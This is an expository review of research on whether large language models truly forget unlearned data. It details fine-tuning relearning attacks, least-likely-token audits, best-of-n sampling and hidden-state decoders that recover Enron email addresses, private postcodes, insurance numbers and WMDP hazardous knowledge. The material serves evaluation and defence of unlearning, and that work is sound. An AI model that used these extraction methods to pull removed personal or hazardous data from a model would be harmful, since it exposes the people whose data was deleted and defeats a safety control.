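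A model could guess 13 per cent of the addresses in this test, where the researchers had derived each person's name from the address itself. When they replaced the addresses with random strings, later training reduced the model's recall from 95 to 1 per cent, and their attack recovered only 2 per cent. That attack used no real records, so it doesn't show how much one using them would have recovered. For addresses outside enron.com, 50 real pairs raised the score from 46.0 to 80.7 per cent, while the self-generated examples raised it only to 46.7.

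### Recovery on a common scale

*PrivUn* measures the depth of forgetting by the gap between a model's score when asked directly and its score after fine-tuning. A large gap counts as shallow forgetting, and 15 of the 19 versions have a gap of more than 50 percentage points. But the original model, which has forgotten nothing, has a gap of 46 points, and the retrained model has a gap of 13. Random mapping has a gap of −5, so it appears to forget most deeply, although it still outputs 31 per cent of the addresses when asked directly.

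Comparing every attacked model with the attacked retrained and original models avoids this problem. Let R be the recovery rate, the share of forget-set items that a model gives correctly after the attack. Normalised recovery is then

N = 100 × (R_unlearned − R_retrained) / (R_original − R_retrained)

A model that behaves like the retrained model under attack scores 0, and one that behaves like the original scores 100. GA scores 100 × (54.27 − 13.14) / (60.60 − 13.14), or 87 per cent. The table shows the scores calculated from the *PrivUn* results, including those for a known set containing half of the Enron records and for the invented authors in TOFU.

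| Method | Enron, a fifth unlearned | Enron, half unlearned | TOFU, a fifth unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 87 | 37 | 61 |
| NPO | 92 | 92 | 91 |
| DPO | 111 | 115 | 76 |
| RMU | 11 | 7 | – |

On this scale, GA, NPO and DPO barely protected the Enron records when the developer unlearned a fifth of them. The attacked models gave almost as many addresses as an attacked model that had never unlearned anything, and in some cases more. The retrained model's 13.14 per cent is already subtracted from these scores, so ordinary guessing should not explain them.

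*PrivUn*'s result for NPO differs from that of Li and colleagues, who recovered almost nothing after NPO when they attacked with self-generated examples. One of their two NPO models still gave 71.0 per cent of the addresses before the attack and 71.3 per cent after it, so there was comparatively little left to recover. The other gave 32.0 per cent both before and after. *PrivUn* used a different model and attack examples that the model had not generated, and either difference could have affected the result.

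### How exact the figures are

The researchers ran the fine-tuning attack for three epochs on the original, retrained and NPO models, and for ten on the GA, DPO and RMU models. NPO's 92 per cent is therefore the only figure in the first column that compares attacks of the same length.

Ten epochs might also have raised the scores of the original and retrained models. If the original had reached 65 per cent and the retrained model 20, normalised recovery would be 76 per cent for GA, 102 for DPO and −4 for RMU. The attack would still have recovered most of the data from the GA and DPO models, but shown no sign of residual information in the RMU model. The 11 per cent for RMU is only 5 percentage points of raw recovery, which a longer attack on the retrained model could easily have cancelled.

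*PrivUn* also ran the experiment on GPT-2-Large, with every attack lasting ten epochs. Under attack, the original model scored 46.72 per cent and the retrained model 42.07, so guesswork could account for nearly all of the original model's score. With a fifth of the records unlearned, all six versions of GA and NPO scored between 19 and 40 per cent, below the retrained model.

The paper presents the sharp rise in GPT-2's scores after fine-tuning as confirmation that shallow forgetting is universal. The results don't support that claim for GA or NPO, because a model that had never trained on the forget set recovered more than any GA or NPO version. They also don't show that GA and NPO erased the data. Without a retain term, both methods nearly destroyed GPT-2's ability to answer news questions, which would also lower recovery. Normalised recovery isn't useful here because the two ends of its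 scale are only 4.65 points apart, so small errors would change it enormously.

It is unclear why the retrained GPT-2 guessed so much better than the retrained Llama model. The longer attack may be part of the reason, but the GPT-2 model also scored 35.17 per cent with only examples in the prompt, compared with 4.95 per cent for the Llama model. If the attack's length mattered, the zero point for the ten-epoch attacks on Llama is too low.

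The Llama results also contain some noise. With 820 records, sampling error alone is about 3 percentage points either way, or 7 points of normalised recovery, so the difference between GA and NPO in the first column is too small to interpret. The KL versions suggest that the total error is larger. The GA model with a KL term had hardly changed from the original and was attacked for the same three epochs, yet it scored 66.10 per cent against the original's 60.60, a normalised recovery of 112 per cent. If its score were used as the 100 per cent mark, NPO's normalised recovery would be 82 per cent instead of 92.

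Some entries differ by far more than this. When the known set held half of the records, the GA and NPO models with a KL term scored identically on direct questions, questions with examples in the prompt, and news questions. Three epochs of fine-tuning then recovered 64.31 per cent from one and 38.27 per cent from the other. Random mapping scored 25.85 per cent after the attack, lower than before it, while the same method with ordinary retain training scored 65.12 per cent. The scores are averages over three runs, so chance does not easily explain the differences. Conclusions are safer when several versions of a method agree, as they do for NPO and DPO on a fifth of the records.

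### Unlearning more records

GA did much better when it unlearned half of the Enron records. Recovery after fine-tuning fell from 54.27 to 30.82 per cent (37 on the normalised scale). The model still scored 26.00 on the news questions and 51.41 on MMLU, both close to the original model's scores. GA with ordinary retain training also improved, to 39.83 per cent, so a faulty entry is less likely.

A larger known set means more training steps per epoch. The extra steps would matter more for GA, whose updates don't weaken as training continues, than for NPO, whose recovery rate stayed at about 57 per cent with both sizes of known set.

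But the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. In another test, the researchers ran GA on only the 10 per cent of records whose gradients best matched the forget set's average gradient. Recovery fell to 32.19 per cent, about as low as with a random half of the records, so the choice of records can matter as much as their number.

Even in the better result, an attacker with 50 examples could recover three in ten addresses from a model that gave fewer than one in 200 when asked.

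### Invented authors

The TOFU experiment avoids two of the problems with Enron. The authors in the dataset are invented, so Meta's training data could not have contained their birthplaces or dates of birth, and the retrained model got only 2.13 per cent of the answers right after the attack. Fine-tuning did not help the original model, which scored 42.45 per cent before the attack and 41.75 per cent after it. A rise in an unlearned model's score is therefore hard to attribute to easier questioning.

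| Model | Known set, asked directly (%) | Known set, after fine-tuning (%) | Unknown set, after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.00 | 26.19 | 8.82 |
| NPO | 5.95 | 38.10 | 17.35 |
| DPO | 0.00 | 32.14 | 12.35 |

All three models reproduced much of the known set. They reproduced far less of the unknown set, even though the developer had never tried to make them unlearn it. On Enron, the results for the two sets had been almost identical.

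One possible cause is an overlap between the attack examples and the test. If an attacker trains a model on an answer and then asks for that answer, a correct response doesn't show that the information was still in the model after unlearning. The Janus researchers prevented this by excluding their attack examples from the test. The published figures don't show whether *PrivUn* had such an overlap, but they limit how much it could have affected the Enron results. If all 50 examples came from the known set of 820, they could have added at most 6 percentage points to that set's score. The recovery rate was nearly the same on the unknown set, where they would have added nothing.

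An overlap could have mattered much more on TOFU. The percentages fit a known set of 84 details and an unknown set of 340. If this attack also used 50 examples, all from the known set, they would make up about 60 per cent of it. GA's 26.19 per cent corresponds to 22 details, so memorised attack examples could account for all of them.

The retrained model's score of 2.13 per cent is evidence against this explanation. That is about nine of the 424 details, so the attack can't have made the model memorise most of 50 examples that were also in the test. This evidence is conclusive only if the attacks were the same length.

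The unknown set gives a more cautious estimate, because overlap could not have raised its scores if all the attack examples came from the known set. Normalised recovery on the unknown set was 17 per cent for GA, 38 per cent for NPO and 26 per cent for DPO. These figures are well below those for the known set but still above the level the retrained model could reach by guessing.

### Other attacks on unlearned models

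Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, compared fine-tuning with other attacks. They unlearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity knowledge from the model Zephyr-7B, using methods including GA, NPO and RMU. They then tried to recover the knowledge by fine-tuning on unrelated web text, on retain data or on part of the forget set, and by storing the weights at lower precision.

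Fine-tuning generally recovered more information than lowering the model's precision did. Fine-tuning on part of the forget set typically worked best, which again favours an attacker who has a few genuine records. Rewording or translating the questions recovered more when the researchers also fine-tuned the model.

This benchmark is about privacy, but its fine-tuning tests use general technical knowledge, which a model can partly infer from related facts. The results are therefore better evidence for the ranking of the attacks than for any particular recovery rate for personal data.

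Qian and colleagues also tested an attacker who has both the original model and the unlearned one, and who compares them to try to tell whether a particular item was removed from the training data. In one experiment on chest X-rays, the researchers retrained an image classifier without the deleted images, so nothing of them remained in the new model. An attack that used only the two classifiers' predicted labels still identified deleted images with 81 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Similar attacks worked on GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Even completely removing data from the new model can therefore expose whose data a developer deleted, if the old model is still available.

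## Experiments that separate hidden facts from retaught ones

A fine-tuning attack trains the model, so it may teach the model the information it appears to recover, even when the attack examples don't contain the answers. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned TOFU's biographies of invented authors into 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and its accuracy on held-out questions about other invented authors rose significantly. Phi-1.5 is older than TOFU, so it had no earlier knowledge of these authors to recover and must have learned patterns in the questions or the biographies.

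An unlearned model would learn the same patterns, and a researcher could mistake the resulting gain for recovered knowledge. To rule this out, researchers need to test the model on facts that are neither stated in the attack data nor implied by it. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed an experiment with such facts in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

### The held-out-facts test

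Deeb and Roger start from a definition of removal. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but imagine a world where it is 1949, and where a developer trains and unlearns the same model in the same way. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights don't depend on which world they come from, apart from the random variation between any two training runs. Write Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. Full removal then means

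I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another.

This definition requires more than matching a retrained model's outputs. In the toy model, only setting Alice's stored digit to 0 meets it, because the other changes leave the digit in the weights. A model whose weights are all zero would also meet it, so utility needs a separate check. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess.

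Deeb and Roger estimate the mutual information with an attack, because calculating it directly would take many training runs in many alternative worlds. They split the facts at random into two sets, T and V, and unlearn both. They then attack the model by fine-tuning it on T, and test it on V. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing all of T and the rest of the training data wouldn't help someone work out a fact in V. Any accuracy on V above chance must then come from information still in the weights.

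A high score on V puts a lower limit on the information left. If a question has four equally likely answers, the right one carries 2 bits. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, an attacker who gets a share a of the questions right must have had at least

2 − h(a) − (1 − a) log₂ 3, with h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

bits per answer to work with. This comes to zero at 25 per cent, the rate for pure guessing, and to about 1.1 bits at 83 per cent. A low score sets no upper limit, because a better attack might have done more.

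### What the attack recovered

Deeb and Roger used Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Three sets covered facts the model had learned in pretraining (the main round of training on general text): the years of twentieth-century events, academic questions from MMLU, and questions from WMDP. They cut WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785 to remove overlaps. For the fourth set, Random Birthdays, they invented names and birth years and fine-tuned the model on them. In each experiment, T had 628 facts and V had 157.

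They unlearned the facts using RMU, training on false answers, or GA with ordinary retain training, and chose settings that lowered accuracy on the retain set by at most 5 per cent. The unlearning text was in plain sentences, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions.

GA and RMU greatly reduced accuracy on the forgotten questions, and training on false answers reduced it less. The attack then reversed most of the loss. Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as the unlearned model's accuracy on V after the attack, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same attack. This rate was at least 88 per cent for the pretraining facts with all three methods. Even when they applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25 per cent, the attacked model scored well on the event dates.

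The recovery rate somewhat overstates the attack's success, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scored 65 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of 57.2 per cent after the attack. That is about 32 points above chance, compared with 40 for the original model, or about 80 per cent of what the model knew.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. RMU reduced accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 57.6 to 28.7 per cent, and training on T brought accuracy on V back to 54.6 per cent. In biology, accuracy fell from 64.0 to 26.7 per cent and recovered to 49.8 per cent. The attack recovered more in cybersecurity, where accuracy above chance returned to about 91 per cent of its original level, than in biology, where it returned to about 64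 per cent.

Feng's objection still partly applies to these results. No version of Llama 3 was pretrained on everything except these facts, so nobody can directly measure how much the attack would teach such a model. Some of the questions are also easy to guess. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, looked at 28 cybersecurity questions after a similar attack. Among the 21 on which the attack had raised accuracy, the correct answer was the longest option 52 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the other seven. An attack could raise accuracy by teaching a model to pick long answers, without restoring any knowledge.

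The event dates are much harder to explain this way. For the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, the options were 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. Learning when 628 other events happened does little to help a model choose between them.

Sondej and Yang accept that the facts came back but attribute this to the damage that Deeb and Roger allowed during unlearning. They ran unlearning 50 times, followed each run with the same attack, and noted when the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1 per cent. The attack reversed only the forgetting that happened after that point. They suggest that unlearning usually breaks something that many facts share, which training on T can then repair. In one small model, unlearning that Paris is the capital of France weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 per cent as much as it weakened the fact about Paris.

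Sondej and Yang describe Deeb and Roger's limit as a 5 per cent rise in retain loss, but it was a limit on lost accuracy, so the two thresholds are not directly comparable. The usual methods also fail under a tighter limit. When Sondej and Yang stopped GA with a retain term at a 0.1 per cent rise in retain loss, it lowered accuracy on the forgotten questions by no more than one percentage point.

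### When the test can miss hidden facts

Training on T can bring back V only if the model hides both in a similar way. If the toy model had a separate gate for each person, training on Bob's digit would no longer reveal Alice's.

Deeb and Roger tried to create this harder case. They trained the first half of a model's layers on random birthdays until the model knew 98 per cent of them, then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. They used other people's birthdays as the retain set so that the model couldn't just stop answering questions about birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent on the forgotten birthdays and stayed at 82 per cent on the others. The forgotten birthdays were certainly still in the frozen layers, and training on T raised accuracy on V to 83 per cent.

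The attack therefore worked against fairly selective hiding. But Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if a method hides each fact in a different part of the model, so a low score after the attack is ambiguous. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports an attack that trained the model on two of five forgotten topics. The model then answered only 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 training steps, and 9 of 60 after 1,000. Either the unlearning had removed most of the knowledge, or training on two topics did little to uncover the others.

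### Facts planted by fine-tuning

The Random Birthdays results were very different from those for pretraining facts. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rate was below 35 per cent for GA with a retain term and for false answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, at most about 35 per cent of the answers from those two methods were correct after the attack. Deeb and Roger also attacked a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it reached 31.2 per cent, so the attack had recovered almost nothing from the GA and false-answer models.

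The attack did recover the information with an earlier version of the dataset, which listed a few names twice with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the recovery mostly disappeared for GA and false answers.

TOFU and much of *PrivUn* rely on planted facts, so producing a retrained model takes little compute. But Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to undo. If so, tests on planted facts would make unlearning look more robust than it is for data from pretraining. They tested only one planted dataset, and it differed from the others both in subject and in how the model had learned it.

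In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison using models that process both images and text. They paired real faces with synthetic ones and real landmarks with fictitious ones, taught the models the invented items by fine-tuning, and then applied NPO with identical settings. In both models tested, performance on the invented items dropped sharply within the first epoch, while knowledge from pretraining declined much more slowly. *PULSE* (2025) found a similar difference in the side effects. Unlearning fine-tuned knowledge reduced a model's general ability by at most about 10 per cent, while unlearning pretraining knowledge reduced it by more than 90 per cent.

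Chew and colleagues also give a formal argument. Let γ be how far the model's score on the target knowledge has to fall. For planted knowledge, the cost to other knowledge can be zero, because the weights from before the planting already meet the requirement. For pretraining knowledge, they prove that under certain assumptions

cost ≥ μγ² / (2K²) − ε₀γ / K

where μ, K and ε₀ are constants that come from those assumptions. The bound is positive once γ exceeds 2Kε₀/μ, and from there it grows faster and faster as the developer demands more forgetting. For planted facts, the argument proves only that a free solution exists, not that GA or NPO will find it. These studies also measured how hard the knowledge was to remove, rather than how easily an attack restored it.

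Planted facts can also survive unlearning. *PrivUn* recovered most of its planted Enron addresses after gradient ascent (GA), though these share common patterns, unlike random birthdays. Deeb and Roger warn that planting can make unlearning look more effective than it is, but that bias would lower recovery, so it doesn't explain *PrivUn*'s result. If anything, addresses learned in pretraining might be easier to recover.

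*Hubble* (2025) avoids the problem, at considerable expense, by pretraining language models with test data inserted and standard models without it. It tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, on its largest model. None matched the standard model on the inserted data while preserving performance elsewhere.

### What the attacker has to train on

Deeb and Roger gave the attacker 628 forgotten facts. Attackers can often recover unlearned knowledge by fine-tuning on harmless text that contains none of the answers, a method called benign relearning. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) unlearned WMDP's hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model on general paragraphs based on public articles. They asked it 70 questions without answer options, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Unlearning with gradient ascent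 (GA) reduced the average to 1.67, and the attack raised it to 5.20. With negative preference optimization (NPO), the average was 1.00 before the attack and 5.08 after it.

These scores measure how relevant and useful an answer looks, so part of the rise may come from a broken model learning to write properly again. The experiment also had no comparison model that had never learned the knowledge. A smaller experiment by Hu, Fu and colleagues is easier to interpret. They trained Llama-2-7B on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, then unlearned the lists until the model no longer produced the pair. The attack text ended at "Anthony" and never included "Mark", but as the model became more likely to produce "Anthony" again, it also became more likely to follow it with "Mark".

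Recovery depended heavily on how often the pair had appeared. When it had appeared seven times, 17 steps of fine-tuning brought it back in every test. With three appearances it came back in 23 per cent of tests, and with one appearance it never did. This suggests that a phone number found in a single document may be harder to recover than an email signature found in thousands.

The choice of text mattered as well:

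| Attack text | Tests in which the pair came back (%) |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100 |
| English female names | 20 |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9 |
| Gibberish | 9 |
| No attack | 0 |

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning attacks work best with text on the same topic as the unlearned material. *BLUR* (2025) concluded that they do, after testing texts with different degrees of relevance. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed that the texts differed in length, so one pass through each gave some attacks more training steps than others. When they allowed every attack the same number of steps and took its best score, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. Against a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about the books.

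Yoon and colleagues argue that shared sentence structure matters more than shared topic. They unlearned ten TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B-chat and tried to recover the authors' full names. One attack used other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the test. To measure the similarity of two sentences, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

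similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer sentence)

The questions about other authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for those about the same authors. Fine-tuning on the questions about other authors also recovered more names after GA, NPO and a third method, SCRUB. After 50 steps of GA, fine-tuning on the same-author questions recovered nothing, while a few updates on the other-author questions recovered names. The same-author questions contained the names the attacker wanted, so seeing a name in training was not enough to make the model give it in answer to a different question.

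The similarly worded attack may recover names by restoring the stock phrase that introduces them. Many answers begin with a phrase like "The full name of the author is" before giving the name. Yoon and colleagues measured the loss on the two parts separately and found that unlearning suppressed the phrase more than the name. To test this explanation, they had GPT-4o reword the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning. GA then suppressed the phrase and the name about equally, and after 50 steps of GA, the similarly worded attack no longer recovered any names.

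The explanation also fits the Enron results in *PrivUn*, where GA seemed to disable the model's tendency to answer with an address rather than its recall of individual addresses. If the explanation is correct, the attack is hard to block, because a company that sells fine-tuning can reject uploads that mention a protected person but can't easily reject ordinary questions about other people based on how the questions are phrased.

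Fine-tuning on data with no obvious connection to the forgotten material can also restore it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) tested attacks with 5 to 1,000 examples from the forget set, the retain set or Wikipedia. According to Feng and colleagues, five retain-set examples raised an RMU model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 29.9 to 62.4 per cent, close to the original 64.4. Related data is still generally more effective. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that fine-tuning on the forgotten subject undid more unlearning than fine-tuning on mathematics or on standard language tasks.

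### Whether the recovered answers are real

A model can choose the right letter in a multiple-choice test without knowing the answer. One researcher fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems and then tested them on WMDP biology. Accuracy rose from 28.1 to 69.5 per cent for RMU, close to the original model's 73.2, and from 26.8 to 49.3 per cent for NPO. But the NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the question, so its higher score hardly meant that it had regained usable knowledge.

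The same researcher also raised the scores by removing a direction from the models' hidden states, and read the models' explanations for answers that had changed from wrong to right. For RMU, only 40 per cent of the explanations supported the correct answer, and for a variant of RMU, 47 per cent did. The rest contradicted the chosen answer or were unrelated to it. A smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern.

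The unlearned models' explanations were partly poor in general, so the poor explanations for recovered answers do not show that more than half of the recovery was false. The researcher also read explanations for questions that the models had answered correctly all along, and only 63 and 60 per cent of those supported the answer. Compared with these answers, the recovered ones looked genuine 63 per cent as often for RMU and 78 per cent as often for the variant. The samples were small, but they suggest that most of the recovery was real, although multiple-choice scores exaggerate it.

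The scoring rule can change the result too. A multiple-choice test can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D or those of the answers written out in full. In attacks on WMDP biology, Feng and colleagues found that unlearned models tended to regain the original model's accuracy when scored on letters, but not when scored on full answers. The difference was clearest for NPO. Attacks that try to extract a full email address or phone number avoid this problem, since a model can't produce either by favouring one letter.

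### Controls for an attack experiment

A sound experiment needs several comparisons besides the unlearned model's scores before and after the attack.

1. Attack a model that never had the data in exactly the same way. *UNO* (2025) did this with image generators. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than the attacked retrained model, while on celebrity faces every one produced more. Only the faces gave evidence of residual information.

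2. Attack the original model as well, and give every model the same examples and the same number of steps.

3. Keep the attack facts independent of the test facts, and look for duplicates. Feng and colleagues also recommend stating how much information the attack could have added to the model.

4. Choose the attack's settings on different facts from those in the final test. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates for six epochs each and reported the best score on V, which favours lucky results. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), a study of models that store facts as networks of linked entities, chose the strongest settings on a separate selection half.

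5. Include a model that is known to be hiding the facts, like the one with the frozen layers. If the attack can't recover them there, its failure elsewhere means little.

6. Use facts from pretraining where possible. Where the facts are planted, the experiment should compare more than one kind.

7. Ask for the facts in several formats, and read a sample of the answers alongside answers the model never lost.

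8. Measure general ability before and after the attack. In the experiment with mathematics problems, a model unlearned using GA with a retain term rose from 26.4 to 54.1 per cent on WMDP biology, but its MMLU score also rose, from 24.9 to 54.7. The attack had repaired a broken model, so the higher biology score can't be put down to hidden biology knowledge alone.

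## Reading the data from token probabilities and hidden states

The attacks described so far all change the model's weights, so one could object that the attacker taught the model the information it later produced. Some tests avoid this objection by examining an unlearned model without changing its weights. They require access to the model's token probabilities or hidden states, so they suit auditors and people who have downloaded the weights.

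### The least likely answer

Hu and colleagues ran such an audit with private profiles. They combined 20 first names with 20 last names to create 400 fictional people, and gave each person a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B on the profiles until both models reproduced every answer word for word. Each unlearning run then targeted one type of data. The forget set covered 20 people for birth years and blood types and five for postcodes and insurance numbers, with four wordings of the question per person.

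The auditor knows the question, the opening words of the answer and the format of the missing value. Canadian postcodes alternate letters and digits, so at each position the auditor ignores every token of the wrong kind and picks the remaining token to which the unlearned model assigns the lowest probability.

After GA with a KL term, the DeepSeek model answered direct questions with meaningless strings that contained no postcode. Yet picking the least likely character at each position recovered about 97 per cent of the individual characters in the original postcodes. The test covered 120 characters (five people, four questions each, six characters per postcode), so three or four were wrong.

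The method works because GA keeps lowering the private token's score even after that token is no longer the most likely, so the correct character eventually has the lowest score of all the candidates.

A model that was never trained on an insurance number would give each possible digit a probability of roughly 0.1. Suppose gradient ascent (GA) has reduced the correct digit's probability to 0.0001, leaving about 0.111 for each of the other nine. An attacker who sees only a wrong answer can rule out one of the ten digits, which provides log₂(10/9), or 0.15 bits, of information. If the attacker can see all ten probabilities, the unusually low one identifies the correct digit. That provides log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, the same amount as when the original model output the digit.

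A score below chance is therefore a warning sign in itself, because a model can reliably score zero only if its weights still depend on the right answers. Random guessing gets about one digit in ten right, so it would miss all 45 digits of five insurance numbers less than 1 per cent of the time.

Hu and colleagues also found that as GA with ordinary retain training progressed, the direct answers got steadily worse while the least likely answers got steadily better, so more unlearning made the data easier to recover. Very high learning rates defeated the audit. At a rate of 0.001, GA with a KL term left nothing the method could recover, but the model's accuracy on everyone else's data also fell to nearly zero.

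As a control, the researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B on the profiles without the forget data. Picking the least likely characters did not change this retrained model's error on postcodes and insurance numbers, and changed it only slightly on blood types and birth years. On all four types of data, the same method gave lower errors for the three versions of GA than for the retrained model. Five people are too few to give a precise recovery rate, but an almost complete match on random postcodes can't be due to chance.

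### Refusal training and NPO

The audit also covered plain fine-tuning on refusals such as "I don't know". This training doesn't directly lower the probability of the private answer, so the auditor picked the most likely valid characters instead of the least likely.

| Data | DeepSeek-7B, error when asked directly (%) | DeepSeek-7B, error in the audit (%) | Qwen3-8B, error when asked directly (%) | Qwen3-8B, error in the audit (%) |
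|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 85 | 10 | 85 | 40 |
| Year of birth | 82 | 3 | 57 | 8 |
| Postcode | 47 | 13 | 100 | 30 |
| Insurance number | 53 | 33 | 62 | 27 |

For birth years, the error is the distance from the true year divided by 20, with a maximum of 100 per cent. An average error of 3 per cent is therefore about seven months. Supplying the opening words of the answer probably gets the model past the point where it would refuse, and the original value is then usually still the most likely one. On DeepSeek-7B, refusal training did not suppress even the direct answers very well, as about half of the postcode characters were still right.

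NPO resisted the audit better. Its models typically answered with a plausible but wrong value, and picking the most likely valid characters reduced the error only slightly. NPO's 55 per cent error on birth years is close to what a model without the data would get, since a random guess among the 31 possible years has an expected error of about 49 per cent. Hu and colleagues interpret the 55 per cent as incomplete forgetting because the GA methods scored higher. But those higher scores are partly due to gibberish, since an answer without a plausible year counts as a 100 per cent error.

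To look for weaker traces in the NPO model, the researchers took its N most likely postcodes and measured how close the best one was to the true postcode. With ten or more candidates, it was always closer than the best of N random postcodes. Some information had apparently survived, although the same search on the retrained model would have been a better comparison. NPO may have resisted the simpler audit because its updates shrink as an answer becomes less likely, which could leave the right characters in the middle of the ranking. NPO also trained on postcodes for only 20 epochs, compared with 80 for GA with a KL term, though at a higher learning rate.

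A low error in this audit is strong evidence that information remains in the model, but a high error is much weaker evidence of forgetting. The audit covers only the model's final probabilities, so a model could pass with the whole postcode still in its hidden states. The auditor also has to choose a rule that suits the unlearning method.

### Repeated sampling and membership tests

People who can't see the token probabilities can still ask the same question many times. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) drew random answers from unlearned models and estimated the score of the best answer out of 64. On MUSE-News, a benchmark based on BBC articles, a model unlearned with NPO scored 41.3 with one answer per question and 90.9 with the best of 64, close to the original model's 96.4.

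Lucky guesses can also raise such scores. On TOFU, the best-of-64 score was 84.3 for the original model but 96.7 for an RMU model. Unlearning can't have taught the RMU model more about TOFU's invented authors, so its higher score more likely comes from more varied answers. The score of a model retrained without the data to be forgotten would show how much luck contributes.

Membership tests use token probabilities to determine whether a text was in the training data. A common one, Min-K, averages the log-probabilities of a text's least likely tokens. In *PrivUn*, Chen and colleagues tried it on the Enron records. It scored 0.436 on the original model and 0.424 on an unlearned one, both below the 0.5 expected by chance. Since the test couldn't detect the records even in the model trained on them, its failure on the unlearned model isn't evidence of forgetting.

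### Decoding text from each layer

Token probabilities come from the last step of the calculation. To look further inside, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each layer of an unlearned model. Each decoder starts as a copy of the model's output layer and learns to produce the forgotten answers from the hidden states of its own layer. The unlearned model's weights stay fixed. For a question q with answer tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, training minimises

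loss = −Σ_t log P_W( a_t | h_ℓ(q, a₁, …, a_t₋₁) )

where h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ and W stands for the decoder's weights. The researchers trained the decoders on 80 per cent of the forget set and tested them on the other 20 per cent.

They applied this to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU, Llama-2-7B on MUSE-News, and Zephyr-7B on the WMDP biology questions, which they rewrote without answer options. The unlearning methods included NPO, RMU, gradient difference (GA with ordinary retain training) and SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO. On MUSE-News they added SURE, which is meant to withstand lower numerical precision, and SAM, which is meant to withstand fine-tuning attacks.

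| Test | Output of the unlearned models | Text decoded from the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU questions | 15.6 to 22.4 (original model 26.7) | Leaked more than the output for almost all methods |
| Continuing a news article | 0.0 to 0.3 for NPO, SURE and SAM, 13.9 for SimNPO, 22.5 for gradient difference (original 56.3) | Substantial verbatim text at several layers |
| Questions about news articles | 38.7 to 53.4 (original 63.7) | Scored higher than the output at the last layers, for every method |
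| WMDP biology questions | Close to zero for gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO | Substantial content, especially from RMU |

The contrast is clearest in continuing news articles, where NPO, SURE and SAM had stopped their models from reproducing the text, but the decoders recovered much of it from the same models. On TOFU and the news questions, unlearning had not suppressed much of the data in the outputs. NPO, for instance, reduced the TOFU score only from 26.7 to 18.6.

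The correct answer to one news question was 2005. The NPO, SAM and SimNPO models output 2004, 2001 and 2000, respectively. Decoders at layer 28, three layers before the last, produced 2005 for all three models.

The 80/20 split doesn't fully protect against reteaching. TOFU's forget set here has 400 questions about 20 authors, and the researchers split it by question rather than by author. If the split was random, a decoder would have trained on about 16 of each author's 20 questions before being tested on the other four. Answers about the same author often share names, places and book titles, so the decoder could learn some of the test answers during training. Using random insurance numbers and splitting by person would prevent this.

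### Why RMU passed earlier probes

A probe is a small model trained to predict something from another model's hidden states. When Li, Pan and colleagues introduced RMU, they tested it with linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state. They trained the probes to answer multiple-choice questions. After RMU, the probes did badly at every layer, which suggested that the hidden states no longer contained the hazardous knowledge.

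Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that this test was too easy to pass. Unlearning can make a multiple-choice probe fail just by disturbing the ranking of a few options at one position in the text, and the model may still have the knowledge needed to write out the answer. In their comparison, RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy, at 31.2 per cent, compared with 41.6 for SimNPO and 42.5 for NPO. Yet their decoders extracted much more from the RMU model than one would expect from its multiple-choice score.

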